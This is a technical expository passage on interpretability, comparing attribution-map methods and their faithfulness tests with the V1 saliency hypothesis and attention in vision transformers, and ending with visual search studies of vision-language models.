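A high value in a Grad-CAM map means that detectors favouring the class were active at that place. The values do not add up to the class score. The map is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, so much of the smoothness of the heat map laid over a photograph comes from enlargement. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid, which discards where it was high or low. A later variant, HiResCAM, keeps this information by multiplying gradient and activation at each position.

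All these methods are still in use. The survey by Sarpong and Commey covers every one of them and describes integrated gradients as the most widely used of the methods that follow a path from a baseline. Its literature search ended in April 2025, so it is better evidence of which methods are established than of which ones researchers have recently adopted. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and five methods based on attention weights to a transformer that classifies breast scans. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, but it can be applied to image transformers because their patches also form a grid.

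### One image, many maps

The engineer has to choose an output before computing any of these maps. Selvaraju and colleagues use a photograph of a cat and a dog, in which the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. In another example, a network answers a question about the colour of a fire hydrant in a picture. The map for "red" covers the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covers the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. LRP also needs a separate calculation for each class, as *What is relevant in a text document?* describes for documents.

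The chosen output need not be the network's answer. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the cat-and-dog photograph imperceptibly so that the network became more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the map for "boxer" still covered the dog. They present this as a sign of robustness, and it does show that the network's detectors still responded to the dog. But someone who saw only that map could not tell that the network had given "boxer" almost no probability.

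Some methods produce maps that hardly change with the class being explained. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that also blocks negative signals during the backward pass, produces sharp maps that look nearly the same for "cat" and "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61% of the time with its combination with Grad-CAM, which is still not very high for maps meant to single out one object.

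Poolpol and colleagues tested how well attribution maps rank image patches when the maps are averaged over classes instead of computed for one class. They removed patches in the order given by each map and averaged the classifier's confidence along the way, so a lower score means a better ranking. Ordinary Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a random order 0.512. Grad-CAM averaged over the three diagnoses scored 0.475, losing most of its advantage over random order. HiResCAM barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. The averaged versions also treated negative gradients differently, which may account for part of the loss. Still, much of the useful information in Grad-CAM's maps seems to have been about a particular diagnosis.

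### A method modelled on top-down attention

Some attribution researchers borrowed from theories of top-down attention in vision science. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) bases its method on Selective Tuning, a model in which signals travel up through the visual system and a competition then runs back down from a selected output. At each level, the competition picks out the neurons most relevant to that output and inhibits the rest.

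Selective Tuning picks definite winners, so its map is all or nothing. Excitation backpropagation replaces them with probabilities. Given that neuron $k$ has won, the chance that the next winner is neuron $i$, one of its inputs, is

$$P(i \mid k) = \frac{a_i\, w^{+}_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h\, w^{+}_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the input neuron's activation and $w^{+}_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection, or zero if that weight is negative. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues interpret the weight as what the higher neuron expects and the activation as the strength of the evidence from below. One can picture a walker who starts at the "elephant" output and steps down through the network at random, preferring active neurons with strong connections. The map shows how likely the walker is to pass through each place.

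In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra because both animals excite many of the same neurons. The researchers created a "non-elephant" output by reversing the signs of the elephant weights, then subtracted its map from the elephant map. This cancelled the contribution of neurons common to both. On difficult photographs from a standard collection, the highest point of the resulting contrastive map fell on the right object 72.3% of the time with one of their networks, compared with 60.4% for the plain map and 42.6% for pointing at the centre.

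This score rewards maps for finding objects, whether or not the maps are faithful to the network. For "sink", the map peaked on the tap. Zhang, Lin and colleagues count this as a failure, and suggest that it happens because taps and sinks so often appear together. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the map was faithful. When their map for "father" concentrated on the child, they took this as a clue to what the classifier had learned.

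The formula is the LRP rule without the inhibitory connections, so a model of attention and a method of accounting for a network's output lead to nearly the same calculation. The competition differs from the one in V1 because it takes place among the inputs to a neuron, after the network has produced its output, and starts from a class that someone has selected. The map requires this selection, whereas the V1 hypothesis concerns what attracts attention when nobody has selected anything.

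### Five green bars

A small example makes the difference concrete. Five green bars stand in a row. Each has a green value of 1, and their orientations are $(0,0,1,0,0)$, so the middle bar tilts and the others are upright. A network computes two scores for this picture. One is for "mostly green" and adds up the green values $g_i$. The other is for "uneven" and adds up the squared deviations of the orientations $o_i$ from their mean $\bar o$:

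$$G = \sum_i g_i = 5, \qquad D = \sum_i (o_i - \bar o)^2 = 0.8$$

The gradient of the green score $G$ is 1 at every bar, so its map is flat. Gradient times input, integrated gradients from a baseline without green, LRP and occlusion also assign 1 to each bar. The flat map is faithful because the tilted bar contributes as much to the green score as each of its neighbours. If the V1 saliency hypothesis is right, V1 saliency instead peaks at the tilted bar. An engineer who expected attribution maps to highlight whatever stands out would wrongly reject the flat map.

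For $D$, the gradient at each bar is $2(o_i - \bar o)$. Turning a bar also shifts the mean, but this has no first-order effect because the deviations sum to zero. With a mean of 0.2, the gradients are $(-0.4, -0.4, 1.6, -0.4, -0.4)$. This map peaks where V1 saliency does. Its negative values mean that tilting an upright bar slightly would make the row less uneven, and a map of attraction has no equivalent of these values.

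Different methods give different values for the same score:

| Map of the "uneven" score | Each upright bar | Tilted bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline all upright | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline all tilted | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Occlusion, setting a bar upright | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the fourth row, the odd bar gets no credit. The picture is compared with a row in which every bar tilts, so only the upright bars differ, and they get all the credit for the unevenness. The network and the picture are the same as in the third row, and both maps sum to the correct total.

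The agreement between $D$ and V1 also fails on some other rows. In a row of six bars with orientations $(0,0,0,1,1,1)$, each bar deviates from the mean by 0.5, so every gradient has magnitude 1 and the map of magnitudes is flat. V1 saliency should peak between the third and fourth bars, as it does at the border between two textures. The two maps agreed on the first row because one odd bar among uniform ones differs from both its neighbours and the average.

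### Which response the system uses

The values in the two kinds of map also have different uses. If the colliculus uses V1 responses as proposed, only their order matters for the next eye movement. An integrated gradients value of 0.8 represents 0.8 units of the network's output score and can be added to other such values, but the network does not use the location of the highest value.

The strongest internal response in a network may not show what its output depends on. For each photograph they examined, Zeiler and Fergus found the feature map with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer. In one photograph, that map responded to people's faces, but the classification depended on a dog. In another, it responded to the text on a car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Zeiler and Fergus explain the case of the dog by noting that the classifier uses many feature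 maps. The later layers give each one a weight for each class and combine them, so a strong response with little weight hardly affects the output. The strongest response in V1 is informative only because the colliculus is supposed to select it.

Some attribution methods ignore internal responses by design. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP does not, and give a counterexample, while Sarpong and Commey say that LRP's standard rules meet it for certain architectures. Both claims can be right, because LRP gives the same result as gradient times input in some networks but not in others.

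The requirement is sensible if the question is which inputs the output depends on, but it also means that these maps cannot distinguish between two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. The V1 hypothesis is a claim about how the output is computed, so it would be false of an animal that made all the same eye movements but whose saliency map arose in the colliculus.

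## Tests of whether attribution maps depend on the model

Two networks that always give the same outputs may reasonably get the same attribution map. But a trained network and one with random weights give very different outputs, so their maps should differ. Some popular methods still produce similar maps for both, because the maps follow the outlines in the photograph and hardly depend on what the network has learned.

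### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the output back towards the input. After each step they computed new attribution maps and compared them with the originals. A map that stays the same throughout cannot show what the trained network learned.

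Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that produces sharp pictures, stayed the same no matter how many layers were random, as did maps that combined it with Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues also applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's ages from their bones. The maps for a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who saw only the second map could not have told that the network had learned nothing.

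In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once. Both methods multiply by the pixel values or something close to them, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. Someone who views only the absolute values can therefore miss the change.

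In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks got more than 95% of them right. The networks had memorised these labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, while the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially.

The guided maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network or training. People often expect a classifier to find its evidence at an object's edges, so such a map can easily persuade them that it shows that evidence.

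### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained the resemblance mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, regardless of the selected class, in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters.

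Take a small patch of the image, $y$. Filter $i$ has random weights $w_i$ and passes on its response only if $w_i^T y > 0$. Another random weight, $V_i$, connects the filter to the class score. Guided backpropagation discards negative values of $V_i$, so with $N$ filters its map of the patch is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(V_i,0)\,w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i^T y>0]\;\approx\;\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

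where $c$ is the standard deviation of the random weights and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The filters that respond are the ones that happen to resemble the patch, so their average resembles it too. The ordinary gradient keeps the negative $V_i$ as well. Positive and negative terms then cancel on average, which leaves noise.

The averaging works because convolutional filters cover only small patches. For a patch of 3 by 3 colour pixels, about a thousand filters are enough for a good copy. In a network where each hidden unit took the whole image as input, 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 filters in a convolutional network.

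Training makes the copy partial, because trained filters respond to edges and other learned patterns and drop patches that lack them. Nie and colleagues found that the network VGG-16 gave nearly the same guided map whether the layers after its convolutional layers were trained or random. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map significantly but hardly changed the guided map.

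### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network's map should highlight it, and a random network's map may too. The two maps would then agree even if the method is sensitive to the weights.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a map of everything in the picture. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to report the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, a network saw two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to name the one that belonged to a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well.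 Both highlighted the relevant object in the examples shown, and their maps for a trained network differed visibly from those for a random one.

This result and that of Nie and colleagues could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. If the convolutional layers determine which patches remain in the guided map, then training a network to ignore baboons could remove the baboon from it. The map would reflect what the network has learned to filter out, but still wouldn't show why the network predicted one class over another. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tested passed once the task was suitable.

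Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The first is that a method producing fresh random noise each time would get an excellent score, because its maps for the trained and random networks would be uncorrelated. Ordinary gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may be part of why they score well.

The second problem is that randomising only the later layers leaves much of the network intact. Such a network has the form $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained early part and $g$ the randomised later part. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, that pixel cannot affect the output, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map should leave the pixel blank both before and after randomisation, so some similarity between the two maps is correct. Networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged,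 can even keep much the same class scores after one layer is randomised.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a removal test, which covered parts of the image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP had done poorly under randomisation but clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the removal test. A guided map may do well because most photographs have one main object, and removing its outlines impairs almost any classifier. If so, passing a removal test on such photographs is weak evidence that a map explains a particular answer.

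### Independence from the task in V1

Under the V1 hypothesis, bottom-up saliency should depend only on the stimulus, so learning a task should not change it. Yan's experiment supports the hypothesis because the monkeys' earliest V1 responses hardly changed as they learned their task. By contrast, an attribution map that stayed the same throughout a network's training would fail the test of Adebayo and colleagues. A classifier's answer depends on its learned weights, so a map that does not depend on them cannot explain the answer.

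V1's proposed saliency map depends on V1 because it arises from inhibition between neurons there, so scrambling their connections should change it. It is also more than an edge map, since a field of identical bars is full of edges but none of them is salient.

A saliency program such as Itti's is a closer counterpart to the edge detector, because it computes a map from a photograph without measuring any brain. After monkeys lost V1, their gaze no longer followed saliency due to orientation. The program would have produced the same map of a given scene before and after the damage.

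### Deletion and insertion curves

Even maps that change with the weights often disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers usually test which ranking of pixels is better by removing parts of the image and seeing how the output changes.

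In a deletion test, they remove the patch that the map ranks highest, record the network's confidence, remove the next patch, and continue until nothing is left. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average confidence:

$$D = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} p_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image with $k$ of its $K$ patches removed, and $p_c$ is the network's confidence in class $c$. Suppose an image has four patches and the network's initial confidence is 0.9. If removing patches in one map's order changes the confidence to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, then $D$ is 0.32. If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, then $D$ is 0.60, and the first map's ranking is better. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a higher score is better.

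A network needs a value for every pixel, so researchers usually "remove" a patch by painting it black, grey or white. A photograph with a painted patch is unlike the training data, and the network's output may change because of the paint instead of the missing evidence.

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this matters on breast scans. They trained a transformer to sort scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant), using 792 scans for training and 116 for the final test. They then removed patches in steps of 5% and compared four ways of removing them. The first two filled each patch with "black" (−10) or "white" (10) on the scans' standardised brightness scale, both outside the range of the test images. The third filled each patch with the darkest value in its own scan. The fourth, attention masking, stopped other tokens inside the transformer from taking information from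 the patch.

These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights from all layers with gradients for the chosen class. When patches are removed by blacking them out, the three methods are hardly distinguishable from a random patch order, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse than random. When patches are removed by attention masking, all three methods are clearly better than random. The same maps of the same network can therefore look useless or useful depending on how patches are removed.

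Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods changes too. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap places at the top depending on the replacement, but their confidence intervals overlap in every case. The evidence is firmer that both beat HiResCAM under all replacements except black. Attention masking is the most principled of the four replacements, but it works only for transformers. The classifier was right on just 57% of the test scans, so the ranking may not carry over to a stronger model.

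Deletion and insertion tests can also give different results. Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by class gradients, clearly beat random order on deletion (0.412 against 0.512), but its advantage on insertion was within the margin of error (0.525 against 0.505). *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found a similar split for networks that label every pixel. A method that intervenes on whole regions did best on deletion, while a gradient method did best on insertion, which tended to favour broader maps.

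*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that tunes maps to these scores directly, ranking parts of an image by optimising the insertion and deletion curves. This is sensible if the curves measure faithfulness. But if the network is reacting to the replacement colour, the optimiser may find the patches where that colour confuses the network most.

### Removal with retraining

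Poolpol and colleagues describe a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, usually called ROAR, which removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images and then trains a new network on the altered images so that they are not unfamiliar to it. If the ranking was good, the new network should do badly. Several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking.

This result looks bad for those methods, but it concerns the new network. Suppose the original classifier recognised huskies by the snow, and an accurate map led the researchers to remove the snow. The new network could learn to recognise the dogs instead and be just as accurate. The map would then score poorly even though it was right about the original network. Retraining measures whether the removed pixels held information essential to the task, not whether a particular network used them.

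The holes can also reveal the image's class. If a map outlines the dog, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the new network can learn the shape of the hole. Later researchers tried to avoid such problems by filling the holes less conspicuously, as in the ROAD benchmark.

### Data with known causes

The tasks Yona and Greenfeld built have an advantage over all these tests, because the researchers knew in advance what a correct map should highlight. FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, is a larger project of this kind that uses artificial birds to analyse explanations part by part. Because the pictures are computer-generated, researchers can leave out a beak without leaving a hole, which avoids the main weakness of deletion tests.

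Researchers who design the data know which features determine the correct label, but not always which ones the network uses. If a bird's species is recognisable from either its beak or its tail, the network may have learned to use only one of them, and a map that highlights the other would be wrong. Yona and Greenfeld could be confident that their networks for digits and shapes used the right object, because neither could have reached 99% accuracy by using the wrong one. Their network for paired photographs was only 77% accurate, so it must sometimes have relied on something else.

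The other concern, which Chaszczewicz raises, is that success with simple pictures does not necessarily carry over to real ones. A method might work when only a bird's beak matters, but fail on a photograph where fur, snow and a collar each contribute a little to the model's prediction.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The largest of the 2026 comparisons, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), applied 13 attribution methods to eight networks, using the same 1,000 real photographs for each. The networks included a standard convolutional one (ResNet-50), a standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and newer designs that restrict or simplify attention. Two methods could run only on ViT-B/16.

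One of their measures, faithfulness correlation, tests whether changing a random set of pixels alters the network's output more when those pixels have higher attribution values. The average scores for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for single images typically varied by about 0.23 around those averages. A statistical test found no evidence that any method scored better than another (p = 0.57).

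The settings may partly explain the poor scores. Each set contained only 224 values, less than half a percent of an image, and there were only 20 sets per image. Nishankar and colleagues also discarded the signs of the maps before scoring them, so a pixel that counted against the class was treated like one that counted for it. This puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage, but it cannot explain the poor scores of Grad-CAM, which has no negative values. On a related measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, a transformer.

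The methods differed more clearly in how often the highest point of the map fell inside a box around the object. A random point does so 61% of the time, because the objects are large and central. Grad-CAM's highest point did so 98% of the time on ResNet-50 and 93% on ViT-B/16, but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a simplified form of attention. Across all eight networks, the rankings of methods had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An engineer who picks the best method for a convolutional network therefore has little reason to expect it to be the best for a transformer.

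Scoring the maps against a bounding box also inflates their localisation scores. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each map's total value fell within the object's exact outline, no method they scored this way exceeded 60%, and Grad-CAM's lead mostly disappeared. They treat this stricter measure as their main one for localisation, but it still measures agreement with the object rather than faithfulness to the model.

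### Which methods pass now

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the randomisation test with 565 photographs. The table gives the average rank correlation, ignoring signs, between a trained network's maps and those of a randomised copy. Values near zero mean that the randomised copy's maps keep little of the original ranking.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
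| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.02 | not included |

The gradient and Grad-CAM still pass these tests, as they did in 2018. Integrated gradients still keep some of the image's structure, and LRP's result depends on which rule and network are used. SplitLRP, a recent variant, does much worse. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 left SplitLRP's pixel ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of about 1.00.

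SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, does well in the table, but *FedXCrop* (2026) found that it partly failed on a crop-disease classifier. On 40 images, after the final classification layer was randomised, the correlation between the new maps and the originals was 0.75 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's maps changed greatly only after earlier layers were randomised too.

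The result of a randomisation test can also depend on the measure used to compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a transformer with a built-in explanation map. After randomisation, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests that it barely depends on the model. But the top tenth of its patches had an overlap of only 0.109 with the original top tenth, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative values can have a high cosine similarity while highlighting different places. A version of gradient attention rollout, the method that did so well on the breast scans, gave similarly conflicting results on the two measures.

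The gradient passes the randomisation test, while guided backpropagation passes it only on specially designed tasks. Yet guided backpropagation beat the gradient when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image. Grad-CAM has the best combined record because it passes the randomisation test and was among the best methods on the breast scans.

EfficientViT-B2 apparently uses the object, but Grad-CAM's map often highlights something else. Occlusion, a more direct measure, put its highest point inside the object's box on 88% of the images, so Grad-CAM's poor result on this network is unlikely to mean that the network relies on the background.

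## How transformer attention differs from competition in V1

Attention weights, unlike attribution maps, help produce a network's answer, so they are the closer counterpart to V1's proposed saliency map. V1 and transformer attention both involve competition. In V1, similar items suppress one another's responses, which leaves an item that differs from its neighbors with the strongest response. Tokens in a transformer compete for shares of attention, and the largest shares often go to tokens similar to the one attending.

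### Queries, keys and values

An image transformer turns each patch of a picture into a token, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Most models add a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information for the final answer. Each layer multiplies every token $x_i$ by three learned matrices to produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the first takes from the second, and the value is what it takes. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

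$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one for each query. The output for token $i$ is the sum of all the values, multiplied by these weights:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

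Papers usually write this for all tokens at once, as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$.

Suppose a picture contains three upright bars and one tilted bar, and each bar is one token. The query of an upright bar scores 2 on each upright bar (itself included) and 0 on the tilted one. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, the softmax denominator is about 23.2. Each upright bar gets a weight of about 0.319, and the tilted bar gets about 0.043. An attention map for this token would highlight the upright bars and leave the tilted one almost blank.

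A token with little attention weight can still contribute most of the output. Suppose the tilted bar has the smallest weight, 0.043, and a value of 30, while each upright bar has a value of 0. The output is then 0.043 × 30, or about 1.3, and all of it comes from the tilted bar.

A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. It combines their outputs and adds the result to the original token. This addition, called the residual path, lets a token's information reach the next layer even if no token attends to it. A small network called an MLP then processes each token separately, and the layer adds that result too. The next layer repeats the procedure with different matrices.

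### Similar items attend, or suppress

In the transformer example, the three upright bars give nearly all their attention to one another because they are alike, whereas in V1 that similarity should make them suppress one another. Increasing the number of upright bars from three to 30 reduces the transformer's attention weight on the tilted bar from 0.043 to 0.0045. In V1, the upright bars should, if anything, suppress one another more as their number grows, making the tilted bar stand out more.

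The formula does not require tokens to give more weight to similar tokens, however. Suppose a token consists of one number, 1 for an upright bar and −1 for a tilted one, and its query and key both equal that number. An upright bar's query then scores 1 on upright bars and −1 on the tilted bar. The weights are the same as before, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the sign of the keys is reversed, an upright bar's query scores −1 on upright bars and 1 on the tilted bar, which gets a weight of 0.71, and the output rises to 21.3. Training could produce either arrangement, so finding out which one trained networks use requires examining them.

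### Odd items in vision transformers

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argued that these networks group by similarity. In their view, each layer shifts a token's interpretation of its patch towards the interpretations of the tokens that match it best. They tested this with pictures in which rows of shapes alternated between two groups, such as red shapes and blue ones. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the average outputs of the attention module over the two groups, in one channel (one position in the token's list of numbers), their grouping index is

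$$GI = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

In ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. This is weak evidence of grouping because the index cannot be negative, and any channel that responds differently to red and blue raises it, even if attention has not grouped the red shapes.

Mehrani and Tsotsos's second experiment used displays similar to those in the V1 studies, with 49 items of which one had an odd colour, orientation or size. They averaged the attention module's output over all channels to get one map per layer, and visited the map's peaks in order, masking each one, until they reached the odd item. Chance alone would find about 40% of the targets within a hundred visits, and most layers of ViT-B/16 found fewer. Odd colours were easier to find than odd orientations or sizes, mainly in the early layers.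 In 2,001 photographs with one odd object among similar ones, the maps of nearly every layer in every model peaked higher on an ordinary object than on the odd one. The exceptions were later layers of two models from the BEiT family.

Mehrani and Tsotsos conclude that "attention" is a misnomer for what the attention modules in vision transformers do. Their results show that the modules fail to highlight odd items as a saliency map should, at least when their output is averaged over channels. But averaging can hide a strong response in a few channels. ViT-B/16 has 768 channels, so if an odd item raised one of them by 30, the average would rise by only 0.04. Averaging over all V1 neurons would also weaken V1's signal. The V1 hypothesis instead takes the highest response at each location. When the researchers averaged the tokens after the residual addition, the maps highlighted odd items more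 often, generally above chance. The network therefore contained some information about the odd item, even though the attention output did not highlight it.

In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) examined the attention weights themselves, using the same photographs. They measured where attention went from a patch on the odd object and from a patch on an ordinary one in 16 models. In most models, early layers gave more weight to objects of the same kind, while deeper layers gave increasing weight to other objects and the background. The share of attention each receives also depends on how much of the picture it covers, so the change from layer to layer is more informative than the shares themselves.

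Pan and colleagues then looked for the cause in the learned matrices. Without the scaling factor, the score between two tokens is

$$x_i^T W_q^T W_k\, x_j = \sum_n \sigma_n\, (x_i^T u_n)(v_n^T x_j)$$

where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the query and key matrices. The right-hand side splits their product into pairs of directions, $u_n$ for the query and $v_n$ for the key, each with a strength $\sigma_n$. If the two directions in a pair coincide, tokens attend to tokens like themselves. If they are at right angles, tokens attend to something unrelated, and if they are opposite, tokens attend to their opposites, as in the example with reversed keys. The directions were well aligned in early layers and less so in deeper ones, and in some models the average alignment fell to zero.

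Training also affects similarity grouping. SimMIM, a model that learns by filling in masked parts of images, attended more to objects of the same kind in its later layers, but this trend disappeared after further training as a classifier. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) found that in models trained without labels, the patches most similar to a given patch tend to lie on the same object. Similarity grouping therefore describes many layers well, but not transformers in general. Tokens may also attend to one another because of their positions, which *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates mathematically from patch content.

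Mehrani and Tsotsos also found that figures and background became harder to tell apart in the attention outputs of deeper layers, but the network may still retain the distinction. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained simple linear classifiers to separate figure from background using the networks' internal values. For most models, the classifiers still worked when textures were randomly replaced, so those networks must represent shape. Unlike an average, which weights all channels equally, a trained classifier can pick out the useful ones.

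### Pop-out in vision-language models

A plain image classifier receives no instructions, so researchers cannot ask it which item is the odd one out. Vision-language models can answer that question, and psychologists' search tasks transfer to them easily. If an item pops out, adding background items should not make it harder to find.

In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked models which quarter of a picture contained a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s. When the target had a unique colour, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, and adding more digits, up to 99 besides the target, did not reduce its accuracy. When only the shape differed, its accuracy fell as the number of digits grew. In the open model Llama 3.2 90B, information about the uniquely coloured target was available in earlier layers than information about the harder targets. Burden and colleagues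 compare this to the role of early visual cortex in saliency, but information can be available early without any competition between similar items.

Another of their displays shows why human-like behaviour is poor evidence of a V1-like mechanism. It used shaded disks similar to those that Lee and colleagues showed to monkeys. GPT-4o located a disk lit from below 73% of the time and one lit from above 55% of the time. People have the same bias, yet the early V1 responses of untrained monkeys barely distinguished such disks.

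*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh et al., 2025) used the same images as Mehrani and Tsotsos but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Models had to name the features in which one object differed from the rest. GPT-4o scored 89.2 out of 100 on the synthetic arrays but only 47.6 on the photographs. The low score may be due to the task rather than to poor vision, despite the paper's title. When the researchers drew a red box around the odd object in the photographs, GPT-4o's score fell slightly, to 42.6, so finding the object can hardly have been its main difficulty. Choosing the right labels from a list that includes "pattern", "shape" and "focus" may have been harder.

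By June 2026, the leading models no longer had difficulty with simple colour search. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) showed six model configurations a red T among black Ts, and all were perfect with up to 32 letters. Wick also counted the reasoning tokens each model produced before answering, as a substitute for reaction time, and found that they hardly increased with the number of letters. When the red T was among red Ls and black Ts, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each extra letter if the target was present.

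A token count that stays flat as letters are added does not prove pop-out, though. People are slow to find a black T among black Ls, and when there was no T, GPT-5.5 used about 80 tokens with four letters and 422 with 32. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens however many letters there were, and was always right, so by this measure every target would pop out for Claude. In the search for a red T, GPT-5.5's token count rose more steeply with each extra letter when the T was present, whereas people's search times rise more steeply when the target is absent.

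Wick's question named the target ("Is there a red letter T"), so the model could use the question to guide its search. The V1 hypothesis is about what attracts attention regardless of the question. A closer test would include a uniquely coloured item that was irrelevant to the question and measure whether it drew attention weight or made the answer worse. Zhaoping tested the effect of an odd eye of origin this way.

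### Bright patches in an empty sky

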